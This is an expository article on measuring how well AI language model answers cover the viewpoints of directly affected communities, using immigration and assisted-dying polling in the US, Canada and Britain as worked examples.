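# Asking directly affected communities for viewpoints when evaluating AI answers

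## What viewpoint coverage measures and whom a general sample misses

Viewpoint coverage is a way to evaluate the answers that AI language models give to contested questions, such as whether the law should allow doctors to help a terminally ill person die or whether a country should take in more migrants. These questions have no answer key, so an evaluator cannot mark an answer right or wrong. Instead, the evaluator can list the viewpoints that people hold and count how many of them the answer represents. A viewpoint is a position together with a reason for it.

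The count depends on the list of viewpoints, which depends on who was asked. The usual choice is a general sample, meaning participants who together mirror a whole population, such as US adults. A general sample contains few members of the directly affected community, the people whose own lives would change with the outcome, such as disabled people in the case of assisted dying or migrants in the case of immigration policy. If these people hold views that nobody else holds, a list built without them will lack those views, and an answer will not lose marks for omitting them.

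### Coverage and validity

Political scientists use the term "Overton window" for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) applied the term to AI in *Position*. They count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. The Overton window of a question is the set of all its reasonable answers, and Overton pluralism means that a single response should represent the whole set. Under distributional pluralism, by contrast, a model gives each answer as often as some population does. If 60% of people say yes to a question and 40% say no, the model says yes 60% of the time and no 40% of the time, so each user sees only one side.

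To turn the aim into a number, call the list that an evaluator checks answers against the reference viewpoint set, R, and let A be the viewpoints in the answer. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, define two fractions:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|A \cap R|}{|R|} \qquad\qquad \text{validity} = \frac{|A \cap R|}{|A|}$$

Coverage is the share of the reference viewpoints that the answer represents. Validity is the share of the answer's viewpoints that real people in the reference group hold. If the reference set has six viewpoints and an answer contains five, three of which are in the set, coverage is 3/6 = 0.5 and validity is 3/5 = 0.6.

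A long answer can score high on coverage simply by including every imaginable position. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) found this problem when comparing model-written feedback on proposed US federal regulations with the comments that people and organisations had filed. OpenAI's GPT-5 reproduced 37.8% of the human commenters' claims. When the researchers ran it seven times, each time in the role of a different kind of stakeholder, and pooled the results, the figure rose to 60.4%, while validity rose only from 18.1% to 20.3%. Most of the gain in coverage came from volume, since the role-playing runs produced three to six times as many claims for nearly all the models.

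A viewpoint missing from the reference set distorts both coverage and validity. Suppose disabled people oppose an assisted-dying bill for a reason that nobody in the general sample gave. An answer that omits this reason loses no coverage, while a better answer that includes it scores lower on validity because the reason matches nothing in the reference set.

### OvertonBench

The leading attempt to measure coverage with human participants is OvertonBench, which Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) presented in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* at the machine-learning conference ICLR. They recruited 1,208 English speakers in the United States through Prolific, an online panel of paid research participants, and matched the sample to the population on age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Of the benchmark's 60 questions, 15 cover political topics like gun control, tariffs and mass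 deportations, and 45 concern values and everyday life, such as whether children should look after their parents in old age.

Each participant received three randomly chosen questions. For each one, they wrote a statement of their own view in 75 to 300 characters. They then read answers from eight models and rated, from 1 to 5, how far each answer represented their perspective. Finally, they voted agree, disagree or neutral on at least ten statements by other participants.

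An algorithm adapted from Pol.is, a tool for mapping opinion in large online consultations, groups participants who vote alike, and each group counts as one viewpoint in the reference set. The groups are fairly coherent, with members approving 85% of the statements from their own group and 49% of those from outside it. A viewpoint counts as covered when the people in its group give the answer a mean rating of at least 4, "mostly represented". Coverage for a question is the fraction of viewpoints covered, and a model's OvertonScore is its average coverage over the questions. The study has no corresponding measure of validity.

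Letting participants sort themselves has an advantage over asking a researcher or another model to list the viewpoints, because the people who hold a view decide whether an answer represents it. But a viewpoint is included only if someone who holds it took part.

The eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.41 after an adjustment for the difficulty of the questions, so a typical answer left most of the viewpoints on the list without adequate representation. Google's Gemma 3-27B scored lowest and DeepSeek V3 highest, though only Gemma's score differed reliably from the average. Covering exactly one viewpoint per question would have scored 0.169. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models covered it raises the score to 0.687, leaving nearly a third uncovered. Newer models have since replaced all eight. The team scored three later models on the political questions with an automated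 judge, a language model that predicts people's ratings. Those models scored between 0.19 and 0.35, much like the older ones on the same questions.

The ranking also depends on the subject. OpenAI's o4-mini ranked first on the political questions but scored significantly below average on the others. DeepSeek V3 did the reverse.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues also report a version of the score that weights each viewpoint by the share of participants who hold it. In their example, they found six viewpoints on whether the government should impose stricter gun control or protect broad Second Amendment rights. Suppose an answer represents two of them: that gun laws should be stricter to reduce violence (about 61% of participants), and a mixed position that accepts regulation while affirming the right to bear arms (about 5%). Its unweighted coverage is 2/6 = 0.33. Its weighted coverage is about 0.66,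 the combined share of participants who hold those two views.

The paper presents the case as hypothetical, but o4-mini has exactly these two scores in the per-question results. The other seven models got zero on both. A zero means that no group, on average, felt mostly represented. This is a demanding test, because a large group whose members disagree about an answer can easily miss the required mean of 4. A model can therefore score zero even if its answer mentions stricter gun laws. Lowering the threshold to between 3.6 and 3.9 changed the models' order somewhat, with a median rank correlation of 0.64 with the original order, but the same three models stayed at the top.

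A coverage score also depends as much on the reference list as on the model. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) adapted the OvertonScore to 50 medical dilemmas and found a mean coverage of 0.86. The reference list was four principles of medical ethics (autonomy, beneficence, nonmaleficence and justice), and an answer earned credit for discussing the ones at stake in the case. Models can readily discuss such textbook principles. One of the dilemmas is whether to hold a psychiatric patient against their will, but nobody asked people who had been held this way what the list should include.

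### Whom sixty respondents leave out

In OvertonBench, 1,208 participants answered three questions each, so each of the 60 questions had about 60 respondents. The calculation below is our own and uses that respondent count, but everything else in it is made up for illustration.

Suppose a directly affected community makes up 1% of the population, and 30% of its members hold a view found nowhere else. That view then belongs to 0.3% of the population. The chance that a randomly drawn respondent does not hold it is 0.997, and the chance that at least one of 60 does is

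$$1 - 0.997^{60} \approx 0.16$$

So the view is missing from the list about five times in six. More than half the time (0.99^60 ≈ 0.55), no one from the community answers the question. If 30 people from the community answer instead, the chance that at least one holds the view is 1 − 0.7^30, which is above 99.9%.

For each question, the OvertonBench algorithm tried minimum group sizes of one, three and five and kept whichever separated the participants most cleanly. When the minimum was three, a single participant who disagreed with everyone else could not form a separate viewpoint.

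| Respondents | At least one holds the view | At least three hold it |
|---|---|---|
| 60 from the general population | 16% | under 0.1% |
| 300 from the general population | 59% | 6% |
| 1,000 from the general population | 95% | 58% |
| 30 from the affected community | over 99.9% | 99.8% |

Enlarging the general sample does find the view, but it is expensive. For a benchmark of OvertonBench's size, getting a thousand respondents per question would take 20,000 participants if each answered three questions.

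Sometimes one person was enough to add a viewpoint. The question on transgender rights produced only three viewpoints, the fewest of any political question. According to the published weights, two of them were held by 81% and 17% of respondents, which leaves room for a single participant in the third. Whether the third viewpoint was recorded depended on who happened to be assigned the question.

The arithmetic assumes that each respondent is drawn at random from the population or the community, independently of who else takes part. Real recruitment departs from this assumption in both kinds of sample. If members of the community are half as likely as other people to be on an online panel, the 16% chance of hearing the view in a general sample drops to about 9%. OvertonBench asked about mass deportations in English only, so a view held only by migrants who do not speak English had no chance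 of being included. Thirty recruits from the community may not be independent either. If they all come through one campaigning organisation and think alike, they amount to a single draw, and the chance of hearing the view falls from over 99.9% towards 30%.

A bigger uncertainty is whether affected communities hold views found nowhere else. If the general public shares their reasons, a general sample will pick those reasons up. We can't settle this by calculation, but the regulatory comments offer indirect evidence. Spangher and colleagues found that safety was the main concern in 39% of labour unions' comments and 2% of industry's. Arguments from personal experience made up 5.8% of human claims and 0.8% of claims from one of the models, GPT-5-mini. These are differences of emphasis between groups who chose to comment, and they don't show that any view exists in one group alone. Still, they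 make it plausible that people who live with a rule have reasons that others would not think of.

Summaries can also underrepresent a rare view after someone has voiced it. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well language models summarise large sets of public opinions. The study increased its sample from 300 to 1,000 people to get reliable estimates for participants who said their opinion differed from that of most Americans. On a question about tariffs, the summaries represented those participants less well than the rest, even though the models were given every opinion. The paper attributes this to the small number of such responses.

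The definition can also exclude a view because too few people hold it. Three people in a thousand are not a significant swath of the population. One method Sorensen and colleagues suggest for finding the window is to survey people and cluster their answers, and it allows for a minimum level of support. They want a filter because a window with no limits invites false balance, which gives a fringe claim the same standing as a well-supported one. But *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) objects that "reasonable" always means reasonable to somebody, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) warns that drawing such boundaries may silence marginalised viewpoints.

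An evaluator can instead apply the threshold within the community. A view that 30% of disabled people hold is then a significant swath of disabled opinion, whatever its share of the whole population. Group coverage, meaning coverage computed against the viewpoints of one named group, can be reported alongside the general score. It requires the group's consent. *Reflections and New Directions* points out that many communities, Indigenous ones in particular, do not want their opinions collected for AI systems at all.

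### The measurement nobody has reported

Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works on pluralism in language models that were public by 14 October 2026. They placed the 29 that met their criteria in a grid, sorted by aim (Overton, distributional, or steerable, which means adopting a given perspective on request) and by whose opinions served as the reference: a population as a whole, countries and regions, or subgroups. Four of the 29 measured Overton pluralism, all against a population as a whole, and none measured it against countries and regions or subgroups.

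None of the four comes close to group coverage. One is OvertonBench, and another is a training method. Of the other two, *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) breaks crowd discussions into separate claims and checks how many a model's answer covers, so the people who joined the discussion determine which claims are on the list. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) compares model outputs with individual human responses, and Wu and Bodhwani themselves call its place in the grid borderline.

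The empty cell means only that Wu and Bodhwani searched the pluralism literature for subgroup coverage, up to mid-October 2026, and found no eligible study to put in it. They used the field's own terms, such as "pluralistic alignment", "Overton Pluralism" and "group preference", and then traced citations. This search could easily have missed a study in which disability researchers asked disabled people what a chatbot should say but never used those terms. The eligibility rules also exclude work that defines its people as a community or by a role, unless it also evaluates against a population, a country or a demographic subgroup. Many directly affected communities are defined in this way, such as tenants on the question of rent control. No second coder checked the assignments, and Wu and Bodhwani themselves say that their empty cells are "not universal absence claims".

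*DOCKET* appeared the following month and comes closer to measuring group coverage than anything else in the survey. It reports coverage and validity against real comments, and it breaks down one result, agreement, by type of commenter. Agreement is how often a model and a commenter take the same side when they make a point about the same thing. Most of the models agreed least with labour unions, as little as 26% of the time for Meta's Llama 3.3-70B. But agreement doesn't measure group coverage, because a model could side with the unions on every point they shared and still leave out most of what the unions said. This is a real possibility, since about three quarters of the unions' claims concerned safety, compared with 6% of the models' claims.

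Wu and Bodhwani end by outlining the missing benchmark. Researchers would put the same contested question to several well-sampled groups, collect viewpoints from each, and record which ones each group considers relevant or defensible and where its members disagree. A stereotype would earn no credit unless people in the group held that view.

So far, the evidence on consulting affected communities about AI comes mostly from studies designed for purposes other than measuring viewpoint coverage. They collect norms for how a model should behave, accounts of the harm its answers do, or ratings of finished answers. A low rating from a disabled participant shows that an answer failed them, but it does not identify the missing viewpoint or provide the list of viewpoints needed to calculate what share the answer covered.

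## Deciding who is directly affected by a question

Before recruiting anyone, an evaluator has to decide whose viewpoints to collect. On immigration policy, the candidates include a nurse on a temporary work permit, an engineer whose visa application the government turned down, and a tenant who blames immigrants for high rent. All of them could say the policy changes their lives. Who counts as directly affected depends on why the evaluator is consulting affected people. One reason is that they may know things other people don't, and another is that they have a claim to be heard about decisions they will have to live with.

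### What people learn from being affected

The argument from knowledge draws heavily on standpoint theory, which feminist scholars such as Dorothy Smith and Sandra Harding developed. For example, a live-in carer on a work visa has to learn how her employer's household runs, but her employer doesn't need to know how the visa works. Standpoint theorists conclude that research should start from the lives of people in the carer's position, who face problems that people with more power can overlook.

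For *A tale of two controversies*, Poletti, Marres and colleagues (2026) asked 127 people in Britain, France, Germany and Canada what makes AI controversial. The respondents were researchers, activists, artists and others already involved in debates about AI and society. Disputes over a specific use of AI, such as facial recognition, tended to involve organised communities with a demonstrable stake, while disputes over generative AI spread concern across the general public. Evaluators will probably also find that the narrower a question is, the easier it is to say whom it affects.

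Matias and Price (2025) argue in *How public involvement can improve the science of AI* that people with lived experience can improve five parts of AI evaluation: getting people who disagree to commit to a shared test (equipoise), choosing what to measure, explaining a system's outputs, drawing inferences from data, and interpreting the findings. HRDAG's *New Research Shows Community Engagement Improves the Validity and Reliability* (2025), a summary from the human-rights data group that Price directs, gives an example of better measurement. Members of the public who reviewed police records recognised sexual assaults that might otherwise have been recorded as improper searches.

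The argument relies on illustrative cases, several from the two researchers' own work, so it doesn't show how often consultation improves an evaluation. The police example also concerns a fact, and a viewpoint involves more than facts, but people's reasons for their views often rest on facts like these. For example, someone who has never sat through an asylum interview is unlikely to object to how officials conduct one.

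The people with the most at stake don't always have the most useful knowledge. An immigration lawyer, for example, may have seen hundreds of asylum claims, while a claimant may have seen only their own. *Who should I involve in my research and why?*, a guide for health researchers, recommends involving the people whose experience gives them the most relevant knowledge, whether they are patients, carers, members of the public or health professionals.

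### Why the group can grow without limit

Under the all-affected-interests principle, a view in democratic theory, everyone whose interests a collective decision affects should be able to influence it. The principle gives the claimant a special claim to a say in asylum law, which the lawyer does not get from her knowledge. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, explains that the principle appeals because a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives lets people reduce the risks they face. Without one, they are exposed to forces they can hardly influence. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, point out that democracies organised by territory give some deeply affected people no way to exert influence. Would-be migrants, for example, have no vote in the country that turns them away.

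An AI answer about immigration doesn't decide anything, so the principle applies to it only indirectly, through the voters and officials who read it. Migrants' claim to be asked for their views is therefore weaker than a claim to a vote, but they would have it even if they held the same views as everyone else and an evaluator learned little by asking them.

The main difficulty is working out who is affected. In *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007), Goodin identified a circularity. Who is affected by a decision depends on what gets decided, which depends on the options and on who chooses between them. So nobody can first identify the affected people and then let them decide.

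Suppose Canada is choosing between admitting 380,000 and 300,000 new permanent residents a year. The choice affects the people who would get the extra 80,000 places, along with their families and employers. If legalising undocumented residents becomes an option, the decision affects them too. If someone proposes a work scheme for a poorer country, it affects families there even if Canada says no, because they miss out on the wages. Goodin would include everyone whom any possible option might affect, which means more or less the whole world. In *Democratically Binding*, Goodin (2011) accepts that an ideal democracy would not limit who gets a vote. Critics reply that this principle is not much use for drawing boundaries, because it excludes almost no one.

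Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) ask in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* whether everyone is a stakeholder in a public-facing AI system.

An evaluator has an easier job than someone designing an electorate, because adding a viewpoint to a reference list doesn't dilute anyone's vote, as adding a voter would. Each added group does take money and time, and eventually the list becomes too long for any readable answer to cover. The evaluator can also break Goodin's circle by settling the options first. If public debate over a question centers on four proposals, the evaluator can write those down and ask whom each would affect. This limits the search, though it will miss people who would benefit from a proposal nobody is making.

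### Four criteria applied to immigration

Even with fixed options, the list of affected people will be longer than the budget allows. Four criteria help to set priorities.

Severity is how much a person stands to gain or lose. Warren's word "significantly" implies a minimum severity. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby discuss a stronger proposal, under which a person's vote would count for more the more the decision affects them. An evaluator can use severity to choose whom to recruit without deciding how much each person's views should count.

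A policy affects someone directly when it acts on them rather than reaching them through someone else. The most direct effects aren't always the most severe. If a mother who sends money home is deported, her child abroad is affected only indirectly, but may have to leave school.

Exit is a person's ability to avoid the effect without unbearable hardship. A tenant may be able to move to a cheaper town. An undocumented worker can avoid deportation by leaving the country, but would then suffer the same loss.

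A question about a system can affect people who went through it in the past, people who are in it now, and people who might enter it later. Those who went through it years ago can describe the whole process and may feel free to talk, but the rules may have changed since. People in it now know the current rules but have more to fear from speaking. Possible future entrants are the hardest group to define, so they have the lowest priority unless they are likely to enter the system.

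The table applies the criteria to two proposals, one to admit fewer people and one to deport more. The entries are illustrative judgements, and details would differ between countries.

| Group | Fewer admissions | More deportations | Exit | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalised citizens | Relatives may be unable to join them | Relatives may face removal | Limited | Mostly past |
| Temporary workers | May lose their route to permanent residence | At risk if a permit lapses | Can go home, but lose the job | Present |
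| Undocumented people | Little immediate change | May lose home, work and family life | Leaving is itself the harm | Present |
| Asylum seekers | Severe if the cut covers refugees | May face return to danger | Often no safe option | Present |
| People refused entry | Less chance on a second attempt | Little change | May try another country | Past |
| Relatives abroad | Longer separation | May lose money sent home | Limited | Present or possible |
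| Residents and workers in receiving areas | Rents, wages and staffing may change | May lose colleagues and neighbours, or face less competition | Can move or change jobs, at a cost | Present |

Undocumented people can have little at stake in one immigration proposal and more than almost anyone in another. Immigration policy is therefore too broad a topic for an evaluator to decide once who is affected and reuse that answer.

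Residents and workers in receiving areas belong in the table because part of the disagreement is about whether newcomers raise rents or lower wages, and leaving these groups out would prejudge that question. They are numerous, so a general sample will usually include them. People refused entry and relatives abroad live outside the country, so no general sample of its residents can reach them. Other things being equal, an evaluator should spend the recruitment budget on groups that a general sample would miss.

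The categories also miss some people who are directly affected, such as naturalised citizens when the question is about immigration enforcement. In the *KFF/New York Times 2025 Survey of Immigrants*, the US health-policy organisation KFF (2025) found that 31% of naturalised citizens worried that they or a family member could be detained or deported, up from 12% in 2023.

### What immigrants think of immigration policy

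Recent surveys contradict the assumption that immigrants favour more immigration and laxer enforcement, which an evaluator may make after settling on "immigrants" as a group. KFF surveyed 1,805 immigrants in the United States, including 1,055 registered voters, between 28 August and 20 October 2025, and compared the voters with Americans in other polls. In Canada, the Environics Institute's *Immigration and the Economy* (2026) uses a survey of 5,603 people, conducted between 12 March and 15 April 2025, to compare 1,233 immigrants with 3,286 "non-immigrants", a category that excludes immigrants' children.

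| Position | Immigrants | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| US: approve of President Trump's handling of immigration | 44% of immigrant voters | 46% of registered voters |
| US: disapprove of efforts to end birthright citizenship | 69% of immigrant voters | 56% of adults |
| Canada: there is too much immigration | 65% | 72% of non-immigrants |
| Canada: immigration has a positive effect on the economy | 61% | 45% of non-immigrants |

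Immigrants are somewhat more favourable to immigration on most of these measures, but the gaps are much smaller than the disagreements among immigrants. KFF found that 80% of Republican immigrant voters approved of increasing efforts to deport people living in the country illegally, compared with 17% of Democratic immigrant voters. Immigrant experience still seems to make some difference within a party. Among Republicans generally, 72% approved of ending birthright citizenship, compared with 55% of Republican immigrant voters.

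Immigrants' experiences differed by legal status much more than their opinions did. Three quarters of likely undocumented immigrants worried about detention or deportation, more than twice the share among naturalised citizens. Yet 47% of the undocumented group called US enforcement "too tough", compared with 41% of naturalised citizens. The undocumented group had only 151 people, and KFF puts its margin of error at 10 percentage points, so there may be no difference in opinion. KFF also counted anyone without citizenship, a green card or a valid work or student visa as likely undocumented, so the group probably includes many asylum seekers with pending claims.

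Other Canadian polls found similar results. The Environics Institute's *Canadian public opinion about Immigration & Refugees* (2025) reports that 56% of 2,004 people surveyed by telephone in September 2025 said there was too much immigration, with little difference between immigrants and people born in Canada. However, the institute's *Focus Canada Fall 2025 Data Tables* (2025) shows that only 424 respondents were born abroad. The margin of error for that group is roughly plus or minus five points, so the survey could easily have missed a small gap. Seek Your Sounds' *Immigration crackdown* describes an October 2025 Leger poll of 1,510 foreign-born respondents, 67% of whom wanted Canada to admit fewer than 300,000 immigrants a year. The government's target is 380,000 permanent residents.

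Comparisons between polls are risky, though. The share of all Canadians who thought there was too much immigration was 70% in the spring 2025 survey and 56% in September. paNOW's *Government poll finds nearly half of Canadians think ‘too many immigrants’ are* (2026) reports 47% in a government survey late that year. The surveys differed in dates, methods and some of the wording. Comparing a group's figure from one poll with the population's figure from another could show a 20-point gap that has nothing to do with the group. The Canadian rows in the table avoid this problem because both columns come from the same survey, but the American rows don't. American opinion has also moved since then. *Fewer Americans See Immigration as Critical Threat; Two-Thirds Back Citizenship Path* (Kafura, 2026) reports growing support for a path to citizenship.

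A bigger gap in this evidence is that the polls covered only immigrants who had already got in. An immigrant with a passport or permanent residence can favour lower admissions without risking their own place, while applicants still waiting abroad cannot. The polls show that settled immigrants disagree with one another, but they don't measure the views of people whom admissions policy keeps out.

### Sharing an experience without sharing an opinion

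In *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000), the political philosopher Iris Marion Young distinguished social perspectives from opinions. People in similar social positions share a perspective, meaning the experiences, questions and assumptions they start reasoning from, but they may still reach opposite conclusions. Young's example was the *Pittsburgh Courier*, an African American newspaper whose columnists ranged from the libertarian right to the socialist left.

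KFF's respondents fit this description. Two immigrants in California, for example, reasoned from their own dealings with the immigration system. One, from Mexico, had worked hard to gain citizenship and turned against the Democrats over people who "cut the line". The other, from Korea, complained of now having to carry a passport outside the house.

A Mexican immigrant might want stricter border control because they once waited in line to immigrate themselves. Many Americans born in the country want the same policy but cannot give that reason. A poll would record the same position for both groups, but a list of viewpoints would have separate entries because it also records reasons. Similar poll answers from immigrants and other people therefore don't show that a general sample would supply all of the immigrants' viewpoints.

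People in the same group can give the same poll answer for different reasons, which the results can hide. In November 2024, Pollara asked 1,507 people who had come to Canada in the previous ten years whether the country had accepted too many immigrants and international students "with no planning" for housing, infrastructure or jobs (*CBC*, 2025). The 82% who agreed may have objected to the numbers, to the lack of planning, or to both. A model's answer that mentioned only the numbers could leave many of them unrepresented.

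Membership of a group gives an evaluator a reason to ask someone, but it is weak evidence of what they will answer. Agreement among five immigrants does not show that immigrants in general share their view, and the same is true of five disabled people asked about assisted dying.

### The decision record

Any choice of groups is open to dispute, so the evaluator should publish a record of the choice with the results. The record should give the exact question, the country and date, the options considered, and who made the choice. It should also list the groups included and left out, with reasons. Here is how the record might look for the question "Should Canada admit fewer than 380,000 permanent residents a year?"

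| Group | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary workers and students who hope to stay | Included | A cut could close their route to permanent residence |
| Applicants abroad, waiting or refused | Included | Much at stake, and missing from samples of Canadian residents |
| Asylum seekers | Included | The total includes places for refugees |
| Naturalised citizens and permanent residents | Included | They know the system and may want to sponsor relatives |
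| Residents and workers in receiving areas | Included through the general sample | Numerous, but the evaluator should check that enough took part |
| Relatives abroad | Left out | No budget for interviews in several countries; sponsors in Canada can describe only part of their situation |
| Undocumented residents | Left out | A cut would not change their status; include them if legalisation becomes an option |
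| People who might apply one day | Left out | No workable way to identify them |

The reasons for leaving groups out affect how to interpret the coverage score. The evaluator left out undocumented residents because this question affects them little, but left out relatives abroad for lack of money. A high coverage score is therefore no evidence that an answer represents the relatives. The evaluator should also publish the record before scoring any model, so that it cannot choose groups that make a favoured model look good.

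## Who speaks for an affected group: disabled people and assisted dying in Britain

An evaluator who wants disabled people's views on assisted dying can look at polls of disabled people or ask the organisations that represent them. In British polls, most disabled people say they support legalisation, but a coalition of organisations run by disabled people says that no such organisation in the UK supports it.

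In assisted dying, a doctor supplies or administers drugs that end the life of a patient who has asked to die. Opponents often call it assisted suicide, which strictly means that the patient takes the drugs themselves. Assisted dying remains illegal in England and Wales after two bills failed in 2026. The House of Commons passed the first by 23 votes in 2025, but it ran out of time in the unelected House of Lords the following spring. Opinium's *Polling Results* (2026), from a mid-April survey, already refers to its failure there, and Associated Press' *UK lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying in England* (2026) describes the bill as "effectively filibustered". According to Bone's *Assisted dying bill defeated in House of Commons* (2026), the Labour MP Lauren Edwards introduced an almost identical bill on 17 June. The Commons rejected it on 11 September by 286 votes to 270. It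 would have let adults with less than six months to live apply for an assisted death, subject to approval by two doctors and an expert panel.

The two sides disagree about whether an assisted dying law would affect disabled people. Dignity in Dying, which campaigns for legalisation, says in *Just 8% of disabled people surveyed believe disability rights groups should maintain* that the choice would be for people who are dying, "not people living with a disability". Disability Rights UK's *Why the Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) bill does affect Disabled* (2025) argues that the bill does affect disabled people, citing evidence from Oregon, where assisted dying is legal. Only about a third of people who use the law there cite pain. More cite lost autonomy, being unable to enjoy their usual activities, or feeling like a burden, all of which the organisation links to disability.

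The legal definition of disability makes it impossible to cleanly separate disabled people from people who could use an assisted dying law. Box and Chambaere (2021) point out in *Views of disability rights organisations on assisted dying legislation* that British equality law counts cancer and multiple sclerosis as disabilities. Many people who could use the law would therefore be disabled, although most disabled people could not use it. The law might still affect those people indirectly, for example by changing how doctors or relatives see their lives.

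### How the same people can support a law and worry about it

Two polls of disabled people, taken eight months apart, produced opposite headlines. Dignity in Dying commissioned one from YouGov. The disability charity Scope, which opposes legalisation, commissioned the other from Opinium and published it in PoliticsHome's *New research* on the day the Lords debated an earlier bill.

| | For Dignity in Dying | For Scope |
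|---|---|---|
| Dates | 11–13 November 2013 | 7–11 July 2014 |
| Sample | 1,036 disabled adults, online; not weighted to represent all disabled adults | 1,005 disabled UK adults, online |
| Subject of the question | Assisted dying for terminally ill, mentally competent adults, with strict legal safeguards | Moves to legalise assisted suicide |
| Result | 79% support | 64% concerned, 36% not |

Scope's percentages leave out the 5% who preferred not to say. Neither press release gives the exact wording of its main question, but Dignity in Dying's *Scope poll finds that disabled people are concerned about assisted suicide* quotes the question from a similar poll Scope ran in 2011. It began "How concerned or otherwise would you be" and went on to mention a law legalising assisted suicide. Sarah Wootton, the chief executive of Dignity in Dying, wanted a law for terminally ill people only. The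 question set no such limit, and she said she would have answered "very", so the poll would have counted one of the country's best-known supporters of assisted dying as concerned.

Disabled people made the same distinction in the YouGov poll. Their support dropped by just under a third when they were asked about people who were not terminally ill. The two headlines may therefore differ partly because respondents had different laws in mind.

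People can also support a law and worry about it. If 79% of a group support a proposal and 64% are concerned about it, at least 43% must do both, because the two figures add up to 143%. The two polls had different samples and questions, so 43% is not an estimate for disabled people, but the overlap shows that the headlines don't contradict each other.

King's College London's *Assisted dying two thirds of public back legalisation within this parliament* reports that 61% of members of the public surveyed would be concerned about some people being pressured into an assisted death. Among those who wanted the current Parliament to legalise assisted dying, 53% had this concern.

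Each sponsor's question favoured its own side. Asking about support "within strict legal safeguards" assumes that the safeguards would work, which many opponents doubt. Asking about concern gives respondents no way to say that the law would be worth the risk. In YouGov's *Survey Results* (2026), from a January poll of 2,103 adults in Great Britain, one in five respondents supported assisted dying in principle but opposed it in practice because they did not think adequate laws were possible. YouGov then listed the bill's conditions, including the two doctors, the review panel and the waiting periods, and 69% of this group said they would support legalising assisted dying on those terms. A pollster could therefore truthfully report them as opponents or as supporters. The details may have reassured them, or they may have answered the second question as if the safeguards would work as described.

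### Polls since 2024

The best recent figures for disabled people come from the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Exploring public views on assisted dying* (2024), an online survey of 2,011 people in England from 13 to 27 September 2024. The council, an independent body that studies ethical questions in medicine, found that 70% agreed the law should change to permit assisted dying and 14% disagreed, with no apparent difference between disabled and non-disabled people. Small differences between the two groups appeared when the survey described particular cases and asked whether the law should let the person choose an assisted death.

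| Person in the scenario | All respondents (2,011) | Disabled respondents (649) | Terminally ill respondents (105) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult expected to die within 6 months | 70% | 75% | 68% |
| Adult expected to die within 12 months | 64% | 68% | 69% |
| Adult not terminally ill, but facing intolerable suffering | 56% | 60% | 60% |
| Child with a terminal illness | 57% | 61% | 68% |

Disabled respondents were significantly more supportive than the whole sample in all four cases. The bill would have affected terminally ill people most directly, but the survey included only 105 of them, so the margin of error for that group is about ten points. The survey also groups disability with long-term illness, so its "disabled" respondents probably include many people who would never join a disability organisation. An online panel is also likely to miss people who can't complete a questionnaire without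 help, including some with learning disabilities or advanced dementia.

Disabled people's support in this survey falls within the range found in recent polls of the general public. In January 2026, YouGov found 75% for the bill and 15% against. Ipsos' *Assisted dying polling* (2026) found support among nearly two thirds of 1,111 UK adults aged 18 to 75 in March. The highest figure in Dignity in Dying's *Public opinion on assisted dying*, a summary of recent polls, is 79%, from the British Social Attitudes survey. That survey asked about doctors ending the life of someone with a painful, incurable illness. This goes further than the bill, which would have required patients to take the drugs themselves.

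When polled about the risks of assisted dying, disabled people are somewhat more worried than others. Not Dead Yet UK, a group run by disabled people that opposes legalisation, commissioned one such poll in Scotland before the Scottish Parliament voted on a separate bill in March 2026. According to The Canary's *Concern over safety of the Scottish Assisted Dying Bill for disabled people* (2026), 72% of disabled respondents agreed that disabled people who feel they are a burden may feel a responsibility to have an assisted death, compared with 66% of all respondents. The shares who agreed that disabled people in poverty might seek assisted dying instead of struggling on were 70% and 60%.

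Morning Star's *Back better care, not assisted dying, public urges* (2025) reports an earlier poll for the same group, in which 72% of disabled people thought access to care should take priority over assisted dying. Neither article names the polling company or gives the number of disabled people polled, so it is hard to tell whether gaps of six or ten points are real. These answers also don't measure opposition, since someone can want better care first and still support a change in the law.

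### Where the organisations stand

Box and Chambaere contacted 140 British disability charities between December 2019 and June 2020 to ask whether they had a public position on assisted dying. Five opposed a change in the law, none supported one and five were neutral. Another 57 confirmed that they had no position, 61 did not reply and had nothing about the subject on their websites, and 12 gave ambiguous answers. The charities all had incomes above £1 million, so the survey missed small groups. The study also analysed submissions to Parliament, in which some organisations argued that a change would promote autonomy and end intense suffering.

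Disability Rights UK was one of the five neutral charities. A letter in The Independent's *Disabled people must be heard when it comes to assisted dying* (2023) explained that it was neutral because disabled people are "a diverse community" whose full range of views deserved a hearing. The charity has since come to oppose assisted dying. Hadi, in *Say No To Assisted Dying*, attributes the change to a review by the trustees. COVID influenced them heavily. Almost 60% of the people who died were disabled, and Hadi says hospitals gave disabled people lower priority for critical care and wrongly used orders not to resuscitate them. The trustees were also influenced by years of underfunding in social care, which many disabled people need to eat, wash and leave the house.

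Hadi gives six reasons for opposing the bill: society devalues disabled lives, inequality limits people's choices, health and care services are inadequate, helping patients die conflicts with the health service's purpose, no safeguards are watertight, and Parliament gave the bill too little scrutiny. Few of these reasons depend on assisted dying being wrong in itself. The trustees' judgement of the risks had changed, but Hadi doesn't mention a vote or survey of members, and nothing in the account suggests that disabled people had become less divided since 2023.

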